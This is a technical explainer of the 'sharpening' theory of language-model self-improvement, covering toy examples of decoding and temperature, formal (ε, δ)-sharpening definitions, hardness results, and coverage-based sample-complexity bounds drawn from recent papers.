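# The sharpening account of self-improvement and preference tuning in language models

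## How a model can improve from its own outputs

A language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, computing at each step how probable each possible next piece is. Developers improve such models mainly with outside material, such as more text, examples written by people, human ratings, and problems whose answers a program can check. Since about 2022, researchers have also reported gains from training a model on its own outputs without anyone marking which ones are good.

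The sharpening account holds that a model can improve from its own outputs without gaining knowledge, because training moves probability toward responses that the model already ranks highly but seldom produces. Huang, Block and colleagues formalized the account in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They use "self-improvement" narrowly, for training without any outside feedback. The term is often used more broadly, as in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to any automated training loop, including loops with outside verifiers and reward models. The sharpening account addresses the narrow case, the only one in which improvement is puzzling.

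### Tokens, responses and probabilities

A user gives the model a prompt, x, and the model returns a response, y. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole response, π_base(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt. The subscript refers to the base model, which is the model before sharpening and may already have had a good deal of other training.

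Products of many numbers below 1 soon become tiny, so researchers usually work with the logarithm. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is zero for a response that is certain and grows more negative as the response becomes less likely.

A toy model with one prompt and two-token responses shows why the whole response matters. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are nine possible continuations, one with probability 0.2 and eight with 0.1 each. After B there are two, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

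| Response | First token | Second token | Whole response | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | −1.02 |
| A1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | −2.12 |
| A2 to A9, each | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| B2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | −3.22 |

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so sampling from the toy model gives B1 in 36% of draws. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it picks A, then the most probable continuation of A, so it always returns A1, although B1 is three times as likely. This happens because greedy decoding picks the first token without considering the second, and A's probability of 0.6 is split among nine continuations while nearly all of B's 0.4 goes to B1.

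Temperature controls how close sampling is to greedy decoding. A model computes a raw score z_i for each token and converts the scores into probabilities q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model learned them. Lower values push probability toward the top token at each step, and as T approaches zero the procedure becomes greedy decoding. In the toy model, lowering the temperature moves probability away from B1, the most likely response. A temperature of 0.5 raises A1 from 0.12 to 0.23 and lowers B1 from 0.36 to 0.30. At 0.25, A1 has 0.56 and B1 has 0.16. Huang and colleagues treat greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling as heuristics because they want to maximize a score for the entire response.

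Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example responses and training raises their probability. Researchers measure how far a fine-tuned model π has moved from its base model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. A model that always answered B1 would have a divergence of 1.02 from the toy base model, and one that always answered A1 would have a divergence of 2.12. Many training methods penalize this divergence to keep the new model near the old one.

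### The data-processing puzzle

Experiments showed that models could improve from their own outputs before there were explanations of why. In 2022 Jiaxin Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reasoning selected by majority vote among its own samples. In 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models, which judge their own outputs over repeated rounds of training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places both in a larger family of generate-then-filter methods and warns that systematic biases may grow when one model both generates and judges the outputs. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) the model also writes its own practice problems, with rationales and candidate answers, from a list of topics.

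It is not obvious that a model should be able to improve from its own outputs. Suppose a source W produces data X, and a procedure, random or deterministic, turns X into Y without further access to W. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, Y cannot be more informative about W than X was. Formally, I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

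The derivation for a self-training loop in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) runs as follows. Let P_t be the model's parameters at round t and X the capability that the training aims at. The model generates data Q_t from P_t, and training turns P_t and Q_t into the next parameters, P_{t+1}. If neither step draws on any signal about X beyond P_t, then

I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t, Q_t; X) = I(P_t; X).

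The inequality holds because training only processes P_t and Q_t. The equality holds because Q_t is a function of P_t and random noise, so it adds no relevant information. The argument assumes that training receives no outside signals, so it no longer applies if a program checks answers against the truth or if training includes fresh data.

In practice a closed loop tends to lose information, because finite samples and approximate training introduce errors. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) gives a small example in which a model acting as judge was repeatedly retrained on its own earlier verdicts and accepted fewer and fewer of a fixed set of outputs, until it rejected nearly all of them.

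Training a model on its own samples also does not systematically shift it in any direction. If the toy model draws many responses and fine-tuning reproduces their frequencies exactly, B1 stays at 36%. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) describes this plain self-training as neutral in expectation. For a systematic shift, something has to favour some samples over others.

### A computational gain

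Huang and colleagues accept the inequality but argue that a model can still improve from its own outputs, because the gain is computational, not statistical. Mutual information doesn't measure how much computation it takes to extract the information in a model's parameters. The toy model's probabilities already make B1 the most likely response, but greedy decoding never returns it and a single random sample usually misses it.

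A procedure that uses only the model can do better. It draws five responses, computes the log-probability of each, and keeps the highest. Because B1 has the highest log-probability of any response, the procedure returns it whenever it appears among the five, which happens with probability 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 0.89. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the winning responses to many prompts. If the training succeeds, one draw from the new model achieves what used to take five. Huang and colleagues call this amortization, because the developer does the search once, during training, instead of repeating it for every question.

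The log-probability here is one example of a self-reward, a score that comes from the base model alone. Other examples are the grade the model gives a response when prompted to evaluate it, and the share of the model's samples that reach the same final answer. Sharpening is any process that moves the model's probability toward responses with higher self-reward. The simplest version, maximum-likelihood sharpening, uses the log-probability of the whole response, and Huang and colleagues prove their theorems for this version. They acknowledge that it is stylized and assumes that the most likely response is a useful one.

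Other papers also distinguish information from access to it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts that a larger computational budget can only widen the set of available procedures, so the maximum accessible information can rise with the budget but never exceed what the inputs contain. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the example of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself. People gained new insights from its games, but those insights were not information in Shannon's sense. I find this example the most persuasive part of the case because it requires no assumptions specific to language models.

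### Why scoring is easier than producing

The self-reward is useful only if scoring a response is easier than finding it. When the reward is the response's log-probability, scoring only requires adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Finding the most likely response is much harder because it means searching all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens.

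Clever search does not remove the difficulty in general. Huang and colleagues prove that finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Their proof builds a simple model with two tokens, +1 and −1. All tokens but the last two are fair coin flips, one for each vertex of a graph, and each flip puts its vertex on one of two sides. The more edges run between the sides, the more likely the next token is to be +1. Drawing or scoring a response from this model is quick, but the most likely response encodes the division of the graph that cuts the most edges, and finding that division is a classic NP-hard problem.

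This result is about contrived models. It shows that a general shortcut is unlikely to exist, but not how hard the search is on ordinary prompts. When the base model gives its most likely response a fair probability, as the toy model does, a few samples are enough to find it.

For self-rewards that rely on the model's verdicts, the gap between how well a model scores answers and how well it produces them has to be measured. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate three kinds of gap. Computational gaps arise because checking a solution takes less work than finding it. Factual gaps resemble the difference between recognizing a name and recalling it, and aesthetic gaps the difference between admiring a sonnet and writing one. To study factual gaps, they invented 150 facts, fine-tuned models from four open families on paraphrases of them, and tested the models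 throughout training. Models from every family could confirm a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on share prices and basketball scores.

In the same experiments, after Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to an invented fact, the models stated the new answer but confirmed both the new and old answers. The verdicts of a model in that state are a poor filter for its own outputs.

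In mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) compares how often three models wrote correct steps in difficult proofs with how often their verdicts on those steps agreed with human annotators. The second rate was higher for all three. The comparison somewhat favours verification, since a model that wrote mostly wrong steps could beat its own score by calling every step wrong. *Mind the Gap* (2024) has mixed results. On grade-school arithmetic problems, filtering by a multiple-choice verdict gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model a relative gain of 7.46% but gave the 14-billion-parameter version a relative loss of 6.09%. When the larger model reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict, the loss became a gain of 1.79%. The advantage of verifying over generating thus depends on the model and on how one asks for the verdict, and a larger model does not guarantee it.

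### Hidden knowledge

Huang and colleagues call what sharpening extracts "hidden knowledge" and credit the idea to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), although the phrase does not occur in that paper. The paper is about distillation, which trains a small network to match the output probabilities of a large one. Hinton and colleagues observed that much of what a network has learned is in the ratios between very small probabilities. For example, an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one it gives to a carrot. A small network that learns these ratios learns which things resemble each other. On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made 74 when it was also trained to match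 the large one's probabilities.

Distillation came closer to self-improvement when the teacher and student were the same size. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained a network, then trained a new network of the same design to match it. The students outperformed their teachers, but they also trained on the correct labels, so the data-processing argument does not apply. The size of the benefit is also in doubt, because in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) an average over successive born-again networks did worse on a standard image test than an average over networks trained independently from scratch.

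Self-distillation in classifiers resembles sharpening less than the shared vocabulary suggests. A classifier with a hundred labels needs no search to find the most probable one, so if self-distillation helps, the benefit is statistical, in that the network generalizes better from its data. In a language model, the most probable response may be too hard to find even when every token probability is available, which is the sense of "hidden" used in the sharpening account.

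*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods such as debate between copies of a model work by searching for a set of answers, across many questions, that is as compressible and mutually predictable as possible. According to its theorem, optimizing for this coherence with a pretrained model as the prior optimizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy when only some labels are available. Maximum-likelihood sharpening, by contrast, scores each response to each prompt separately, so it does not use agreement between answers to different questions.

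A model's internal states can also hold knowledge that its output probabilities don't reveal. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of three open models to tell right answers from wrong ones, and compared it with scores that use only token probabilities. On about 1,700 factual questions, the classifier ranked answers better by a relative margin of 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. It learned from labelled questions, so the method used some outside supervision. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. Sampling responses and keeping the best cannot recover such an answer, however good the score, because the answer is never among the samples.

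## The formal definition of a sharpened model

Huang and colleagues start from a general objective. On every prompt x, the sharpened model π̂ should return the response with the highest self-reward:

π̂(x) ≈ argmax_y r_self(y | x; π_base).

The expression argmax_y means the response y with the largest self-reward r_self, which is computed from π_base. The formula works with any self-reward. In maximum-likelihood sharpening, r_self(y | x) = log π_base(y | x). Because the logarithm keeps probabilities in the same order, the target is then the most likely response, y*(x).

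Some later work also allows a softer target. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes sharpening as either finding the most likely response or sampling from the power distribution, which is the base distribution over whole responses raised to a power α greater than 1 and renormalized. In the toy model, α = 2 raises B1's probability from 0.36 to 0.74. As α grows, that probability approaches 1, so sampling from the power distribution approaches always choosing the most likely response.

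### Two tolerances

Training will rarely meet the objective exactly on every prompt, so Huang and colleagues allow two kinds of error. Let μ be the distribution from which prompts come. A model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened relative to π_base if

P_{x∼μ}[ π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε.

On a given prompt, the model may fail to give its base model's most likely response with probability at most δ, and it may exceed this limit on at most a share ε of prompts. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the model gives that response at least 80% of the time on at least 95% of prompts, so a single response to a random prompt matches it with probability at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The model may respond in any way to the remaining prompts. If several responses tie for the highest probability under the base model, y*(x) is the set of them, and the model's probabilities for them are added.

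The definition compares a model with the base model's most likely responses, so confidence alone does not make a model sharpened. A model that always answered A1 would be completely certain, but it would give B1 no probability and fail the definition for every δ below 1. The definition also does not require correctness, so if the base model's most likely responses are all wrong, a perfectly sharpened model is wrong every time.

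### Why more than half is enough

Greedy decoding fails on the toy model, but it works on any model that is sharpened enough. Huang and colleagues prove that if a model gives one response more than half of its probability, greedy decoding returns that response.

The proof uses the fact that a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. No factor exceeds 1, so none is smaller than the product. If the product is above one half, every token has a conditional probability above one half, which makes it the most likely token at its step. Greedy decoding picks the response's first token, then the second by the same argument, and so on to the end.

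No threshold below one half guarantees that greedy decoding finds the most likely response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.51 or B with probability 0.49, and that B has one possible continuation while A has two equally likely ones. The response starting with B is the most likely, with probability 0.49 against 0.255 for each response starting with A, but greedy decoding chooses A first. Moving A's probability closer to one half brings the probability of the missed response as close to one half as desired. If A and B each have probability exactly one half, they tie, and greedy decoding may choose A.

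The table applies the definition to several models built from the toy base model. There is only one prompt, so ε is zero and the third column gives the smallest δ for which each model is sharpened.

| Model | Probability of B1 | Smallest δ | Greedy decoding returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.36 | 0.64 | A1 |
| Base model at temperature 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.84 | A1 |
| Exact copy of best-of-2 | 0.59 | 0.41 | B1 |
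| Power distribution, α = 2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | B1 |
| Exact copy of best-of-5 | 0.89 | 0.11 | B1 |

The proposition does not apply to the base model, which gives B1 a probability below one half. Training on the better of two draws is enough to raise B1 above one half, because B1 appears at least once in two draws with probability 1 − 0.64² = 0.59. A probability above one half is sufficient for greedy decoding to find B1, but not necessary. If B had probability 0.52 in the base model, B1 would have about 0.47 and greedy decoding would find it.

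For a language model, training only has to push δ below one half, because greedy decoding can then find the target response by generating one response per question. Huang and colleagues therefore treat δ as a constant in their main results and focus more on ε.

The proposition requires a unique most likely response. Suppose two responses tie at 0.3 each, one starting with B and the other with C, while four responses starting with A have 0.1 each. The tied pair has 0.6 of the probability, but greedy decoding starts with A because the A responses total 0.4, more than B or C alone.

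### Approximate maximizers

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties matter for long responses, where two versions may differ only in a synonym. The exact definition treats the slightly less likely version as a complete miss. It also makes the target very hard to hit when the base model spreads its probability over many versions of nearly the same response. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues therefore define a set of approximate maximizers:

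y*_γ(x) = { y : π_base(y | x) ≥ (1 − γ) · max_{y′} π_base(y′ | x) }, with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

At γ = 0 the set contains only the most likely response or responses. At γ = 0.5 it also contains every response at least half as likely as the top one. A model is (ε, δ, γ)-sharpened if it gives this set at least 1 − δ of its probability on all but a fraction ε of prompts. A sampled response is more likely to fall in the larger set, so the coverage coefficient for this version is never larger than the original.

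The December 2024 version of the paper contains a second, conflicting definition. In a remark in the main text, Huang and colleagues apply the factor 1 − γ to log-probabilities, requiring log π_base(y | x) ≥ (1 − γ) · max log π_base. Log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying by a number below 1 puts the threshold above the log-probability of the best response. In the toy model, the best response, B1, has a log-probability of −1.02, and γ = 0.1 would set the threshold at −0.92, which no response reaches. The ICLR version omits the formula from the remark, and the appendices of both versions use probabilities.

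How much the relaxation loosens the definition depends on the length of the responses. In the toy model, γ = 0.7 lets in A1, so a model that always gave the greedy answer would count as perfectly sharpened. For long responses, even γ = 0.5 is strict, because it lets in only responses whose log-probability is within 0.69 of the maximum. Huang and colleagues plot the log-probabilities of responses that Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, gave to competition mathematics problems on a scale from −400 to 0, where a difference of 0.69 is very small.

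### Finding the most likely response

The definition sets a target that can be very hard to find. In the NP-hardness proof by Huang and colleagues, a response encodes a division of a graph's vertices into two sides. The second-to-last token is likely to be +1 if more than half of the graph's edges run between the sides, and −1 if fewer do. The final token prevents a division that cuts hardly any edges from producing a response as likely as one that cuts the most. After +1 it is almost certainly +1 again, while after −1 it is equally likely to be +1 or −1, which halves the probability of the response. The graph has an odd number of edges, so some division cuts more than half of them, and the most likely response must encode a division that cuts the most edges.

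Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, give a shorter proof based on SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes it true. Their model writes m random bits, one for each variable. If the bits satisfy the formula, the model stops, and the response has probability 2^−m. Otherwise it adds one of two filler tokens at random before stopping, so each such response has probability 2^−(m+1). If any assignment satisfies the formula, the most likely response contains one, so a method that finds the most likely response also solves SAT.

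Pachet and Roy also consider whether any response of a given length has at least a given probability. This question is NP-complete, which means that producing such a response is as hard as solving SAT, even though anyone can score a proposed response quickly by multiplying its token probabilities.

In their model, every response that fails the formula is exactly half as likely as one that satisfies it. At γ = 0.5, all responses therefore count as approximate maximizers and a single draw is enough, but for any smaller γ the problem is as hard as before. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that for recurrent networks, an older type of language model, finding the highest-weighted string is undecidable in general. If the string's length may grow only polynomially, the problem is NP-complete and APX-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can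 get arbitrarily close to the best string unless P = NP.

Repeated sampling is infeasible on the hardest of these cases. If a formula with 100 variables has one satisfying assignment, the base model in Pachet and Roy's construction produces it about once in 10^30 draws. Huang and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that the coverage coefficient, the average of 1 / π_base(y*(x) | x) over prompts, is not too large.

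### Counting queries instead of computing time

A worst-case hardness result does not help anyone compare training methods. The natural alternative is to prove a minimum computing time for any method. But an algorithm that can read the base model's parameters already has all the information it needs, so the proof would have to show that the computation itself takes a long time. Theorists have few tools for this, which is also why the P versus NP question is still open.

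Huang and colleagues avoid this by hiding the parameters from the learner, the algorithm that produces the sharpened model. In their sample-and-evaluate framework, the learner may draw n prompts from μ. For each prompt, it may draw N responses from the base model and see the likelihood π_base(y | x) of each. It has no other access to the base model. The framework measures the learner's use of the base model by the total number of responses, m = n · N, which is 50,000 if the learner draws 50 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

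When the parameters are hidden, the learner is limited by information rather than computing time, and a limit on information is much easier to measure. If the base model gives a response once in 1,000 draws, a learner with no other information needs about 1,000 draws to see it. Such arguments do not depend on whether P equals NP. There is a precedent in optimization theory, where researchers count how often an algorithm must evaluate a function. The count also gives a lower bound on running time, because any algorithm that works within the framework needs at least m steps.

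In this framework, a learner is efficient if the number of queries it makes grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and a constant that depends on the problem. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound in which that constant is the coverage coefficient.

The count m does not include the work of training, because the theorems assume that fine-tuning finds the best-fitting model of its kind. The bound also does not apply to methods with more access to the model, such as beam search, which uses the token probabilities directly to extend several partial responses side by side and keep the most probable ones. With room for two partial responses, beam search keeps both A and B in the toy model and finds B1 without any random draws, although it has no such guarantee in general.

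### Whether a trained model can represent the answer

Even after a learner finds the most likely responses, the model's design may prevent it from producing a model that gives them. A design's model class is the set of models that can be reached by changing its parameters. For their result on best-of-N training, Huang and colleagues assume that the class contains a model that reproduces the distribution of the winning responses. They also construct a case in which no model in the class is sharpened.

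The case uses a model that computes each token's raw score as a weighted sum of fixed features, so training can change only the weights. Responses have two tokens, and the vocabulary has n tokens, numbered from 1. In the first position, tokens 1 and 2 have identical features, so they get the same probability whatever the weights. The base model gives each of them a probability of almost one half. After token 2 it nearly always writes token 1, and after token 1 it chooses uniformly from the whole vocabulary.

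With a vocabulary of 1,000, the response (2, 1) has a probability of almost one half, and each response that starts with token 1 has about 0.0005, so (2, 1) is the unique most likely response by a wide margin. But token 2 can never have more than half of the probability in the first position, because token 1 always has an equal share. No model in the class gives (2, 1) more than one half, so none is (ε, δ)-sharpened for any δ below one half. This condition appears as δ > 1/2 in the last line of the published proof, which must be a slip, since the bound excludes values below one half.

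This obstacle affects only training. Drawing five responses from the base model and keeping the most likely one doesn't require a single model that represents the result, and it returns (2, 1) about 97% of the time. One-token responses don't have the problem either, because scaling up the weights concentrates the probability on the top token.

Real language models learn their own features, so they don't necessarily have this defect. But any model that runs efficiently has limits. Every distribution over responses factors into next-token probabilities, and *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) characterizes which distributions a sampler can produce efficiently one token at a time. The analysis allows any architecture and any training procedure, as long as the computation is polynomial in the length of the output.

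Pachet and Roy's construction suggests that some sharpened models lie beyond those limits. Suppose a base model receives a formula as its prompt and then behaves as they describe, which takes little computation. If an equally fast model were sharpened on every formula, it would return a satisfying assignment with probability at least 1 − δ whenever one exists. Checking an assignment is easy, so a few draws would solve SAT, which few computer scientists believe any fast method can do. Training can therefore save the computation that repeated search requires, but it probably cannot make every hard search easy. Because of ε, a model can fail on the hardest formulas and still count as sharpened if they make up a small enough share of its prompts.

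## How the base model's coverage limits the gain

The tolerance ε lets a sharpened model fail on some prompts. It tends to fail on prompts where the base model rarely produces its own most likely response, because a method that learns by sampling cannot select a response it never draws. Coverage, the probability that the base model assigns to the desired responses, therefore determines how many samples a search needs.

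### Draws needed for one prompt

Suppose the base model gives a response probability p. Each draw misses it with probability 1 − p, so N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. At least one draw finds it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Because 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), the chance of missing is at most e^(−pN). To keep that chance below ρ, it is enough to draw

N ≥ log(1/ρ) / p

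responses. For B1 in the toy model, p = 0.36, and a failure chance of ρ = 0.05 gives 8.3, or nine draws. The exact formula needs only seven, since 0.64⁷ is about 0.044. The difference disappears for rare responses. At p = 0.001, both formulas give about 3,000 draws.

Huang and colleagues prove this as a guarantee that best-of-N, scored by log-probability, returns the most likely response. The guarantee also covers approximate maximizers, with p as the total probability of the set of such responses. If any member of the set is among the draws, the winner is at least as likely as that member, so it also belongs to the set. In the toy model, γ = 0.7 adds A1 to the set, which raises p to 0.48 and reduces the number of draws needed from seven to five.

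The number of draws needed rises much faster as the response becomes rarer than as the required reliability increases. Dividing the failure chance ρ by ten adds 2.3/p draws, while dividing the response's probability p by ten multiplies the number of draws by ten.

### Averaging over prompts

A developer has many prompts, and the base model covers some much better than others. Huang and colleagues summarize this with the coverage coefficient,

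C_cov = E_{x∼μ}[ 1 / π_base(y*(x) | x) ].

If a model gives its most likely response to a prompt with probability p, it takes 1/p samples on average to draw that response. The coverage coefficient is the average of 1/p over prompts. It is 1 for a model that always gives its most likely response and 2.8 for the toy model. At worst it equals the number of possible responses, which grows exponentially with response length.

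Badly covered prompts dominate C_cov, the average waiting time. Suppose the most likely response has probability 0.36 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half. The expected waits are 2.8 and 1,000 draws, so C_cov is about 501, nearly all of it from the second half. The average probability of the most likely response is 0.18, which corresponds to a wait of only 5.5 draws. The table shows how often best-of-N finds the most likely response in this example.

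| Draws per prompt | Easy half | Hard half | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 0.5% | 45% |
| 50 | 100% | 5% | 52% |
| 500 | 100% | 39% | 70% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 95% | 97.5% |

Increasing the number of draws tenfold, from 5 to 50, gains seven points, most of them on the easy half of the prompts. The other half has barely begun to benefit at 50 draws, but a developer who tried only these two settings might conclude that sampling had stopped helping.

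A few prompts with very small p can also make C_cov misleadingly large. If one prompt in a hundred has p = 10⁻⁶, C_cov is at least 10,000, even if the model always gives its most likely response on the other 99. A sharpened model with ε = 0.01 is allowed to fail on that one prompt, so a single draw per prompt would be enough.

Conversely, a small C_cov limits how many prompts can have a low p. By Markov's inequality, at most a share ε of prompts can have p below ε/C_cov. In the half-and-half example with ε = 0.05, this threshold is about 0.0001, a tenth of the lowest p on any prompt. A developer who knew only C_cov would therefore plan for about 30,000 draws per prompt instead of 3,000.

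### A lower bound for every sampling method

Best-of-N is only one method, and another might get by with fewer queries. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound for every learner in their sample-and-evaluate framework, where the learner sees only sampled responses and their likelihoods. For any C ≥ 1 and any ε between 0 and 1, they construct a class of models Π. Every model in the class has a unique most likely response to each prompt and a coverage coefficient of at most a constant times C. The learner knows the class but not which of its members is the base model. To succeed whichever member it is, the learner needs a number of queries m of at least the order of

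C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε))).

The learner succeeds if its model gives the base model's most likely response more than half of the probability on at least a share 1 − ε of prompts, on average over the learner's random samples. Greedy decoding returns any response with more than half of the probability. |Π| is the number of models in the class, so log|Π| measures how much the learner has to learn. Doubling C roughly doubles the bound, and halving ε roughly quadruples it.

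The proof hides one favoured response on each of d hard prompts. A single easy prompt comes up with probability 1 − Δ and always gets the same response, and the remaining probability Δ is spread evenly over the hard prompts. On each hard prompt, the base model gives the favoured response probability 2/M and each of the other M − 1 responses slightly less than 1/M. The favoured response can be any of the M, independently for each hard prompt, so the class has M^d members.

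The learner can identify the favoured response once it draws it, because that response has likelihood 2/M. Until then, every response it has not drawn is equally likely to be the favoured one, so it needs on the order of M draws on each hard prompt. Only a share Δ of its queries go to hard prompts, and that share is split among d of them, so the total number of queries is on the order of dM/Δ.

The remaining step is to choose Δ and M. Huang and colleagues set Δ = 16ε and show that a learner with too few queries gets at least an eighth of the hard prompts wrong. That is at least 2ε of all prompts, which exceeds the tolerance. They set M in proportion to C/ε, which keeps the coverage coefficient, (1 − Δ) + Δ · M/2, on the order of C. Substituting both into dM/Δ gives dC/ε², which matches the stated bound because log|Π| = d log M. One factor of 1/ε comes from the rarity of the hard prompts.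 The other appears because rare prompts can have very poor coverage without raising the average much.

With ε = 0.01, Δ is 0.16. If there are 100 hard prompts with 1,000 responses each, the coverage coefficient is about 81, and the learner needs on the order of 100 × 1,000 / 0.16 = 625,000 queries. About 84% of these go to the easy prompt, which needs only one draw, because the framework fixes the same number of draws for every prompt. If the learner can choose the number of draws for each prompt, the 1/ε² in the bound falls to 1/ε.

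The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that a difficult model class exists, but it does not prove that any particular language model belongs to one. In the constructed class, knowing the favoured response to one hard prompt does not help a learner predict the favoured response to another. Real prompts resemble each other, and what a model learns from fine-tuning on one algebra problem can carry over to the next. The responses in the construction also have no internal structure that a learner could use to guide its search.

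On the hard prompts, the base model also spreads its probability almost evenly across responses. With 1,000 responses, the favoured one has a probability of 0.2% and each of the others about 0.1%. There is little reason to expect such a slight preference to pick out a better response, so a developer might lose nothing by failing on these prompts. However, the favoured response is still about twice as likely as any other, so near-ties do not explain the difficulty. The proof also works for approximate sharpening with γ = 0.5.

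### The most likely response and the correct ones

The lower bound concerns the base model's coverage of the most likely response, but users want a correct response, which the model may cover much better or worse. Consider a 300-token solution to a mathematics problem in which every token has a conditional probability of 0.95. The whole solution has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so it would appear about once in 5 million draws. Even if it is the most likely response, a practical number of samples is unlikely to include it. The same model may still answer the problem correctly four times out of five, because a huge number of differently worded solutions reach the right answer.

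The reverse can happen on a question that invites a common mistake, where the mistake may have probability 0.36 and all correct responses together only 0.001. Seven draws will then probably find the most likely response, which is wrong. An equal chance of finding a correct response takes about 3,000 draws, and selecting it requires a score that ranks it above the wrong ones.

If the base model rarely samples its most likely response, maximum-likelihood sharpening needs many samples to reach its formal goal. Accuracy can still improve short of that goal if the more likely responses among the draws tend to be better. Poor coverage of correct responses is a stricter limit. If the base model gives correct responses to prompt x a total probability of q(x), best-of-N is correct with probability at most 1 − (1 − q(x))^N, even if the score is perfect. The questions that Gekhman and colleagues' models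 never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts are an extreme case.

Huang and colleagues measured coverage of correct answers directly. For each prompt, they drew 50 responses from each of seven models, at temperature 1 and with at most 512 tokens per response, and checked whether any had the correct answer. The models included several from Microsoft's Phi family, Llama3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The tasks were grade-school and competition mathematics, true-or-false logic puzzles, and college-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In the main text, they report that all the models almost always produced a correct answer on every task, but in the figure caption they claim this only for most prompts and most pairs of model and task.

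On several of these tasks, random guessing is enough to pass the check. Guessing on a true-or-false question would almost certainly give the right answer at least once in 50 attempts. With four options, it would miss the right answer in only about one in 1.7 million sets of 50 attempts. A model can therefore pass without favouring the correct answer. The mathematics tasks are more informative because a random guess at a number is seldom right, although the experiment kept only competition problems whose answers matched a pattern for digits. The check also compares only final answers, so it counts a response that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning.

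The developer also cannot learn much about rare responses from fifty draws. The draws will include a correct answer with 95% probability if correct answers have about 6% of the model's probability, and will include none with 95% probability if correct answers have 0.1%. A prompt that fails the check might need a few hundred draws or a few million to produce a correct answer.

Huang and colleagues cite these results, and similar ones by other researchers, as a reason to think that C_cov may be small on standard tasks despite the enormous number of possible responses. The results measure the probability of reaching a correct answer by any route, while C_cov depends on the probability of one particular response, word for word, so they do not directly support that conclusion. For answers with long reasoning, the second probability can be millions of times smaller. The results do support the claim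 that, on these tasks, a better way of choosing among 50 responses could raise accuracy a good deal.

### Coverage and prediction loss

Coverage comes from the base model's earlier training, which mostly teaches it to predict the next token of existing text. Developers judge that training by the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to text from the data. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that this average can be a poor guide to how well a model covers good responses, and propose a quantity they call the coverage profile.

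Let π be a reference distribution over responses, for example the one that generated the training data, and π̂ the trained model. The coverage profile at N is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P_{x∼μ, y∼π(·|x)}[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ].

The coverage profile at N is the share of reference responses that the model produces at least N times less often than the reference does. Despite the name, lower values mean better coverage. The KL divergence of the reference π from the model π̂ is the average of log(π/π̂) over reference responses, and it differs from the cross-entropy loss by a constant that does not depend on the model. The loss therefore depends on the model only through the mean of these log-ratios, while the profile describes their whole distribution, including the rare large values.

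The half-and-half example shows the difference. If the reference always gives the base model's most likely response, the ratio is 1/p, which is 2.8 on the easy half and 1,000 on the hard half. C_cov is the average of these, about 501. The profile at N = 50 is 0.5 because half the prompts have a ratio above 50. Fifty draws miss the most likely response on 48% of prompts, which is close to the profile's value.

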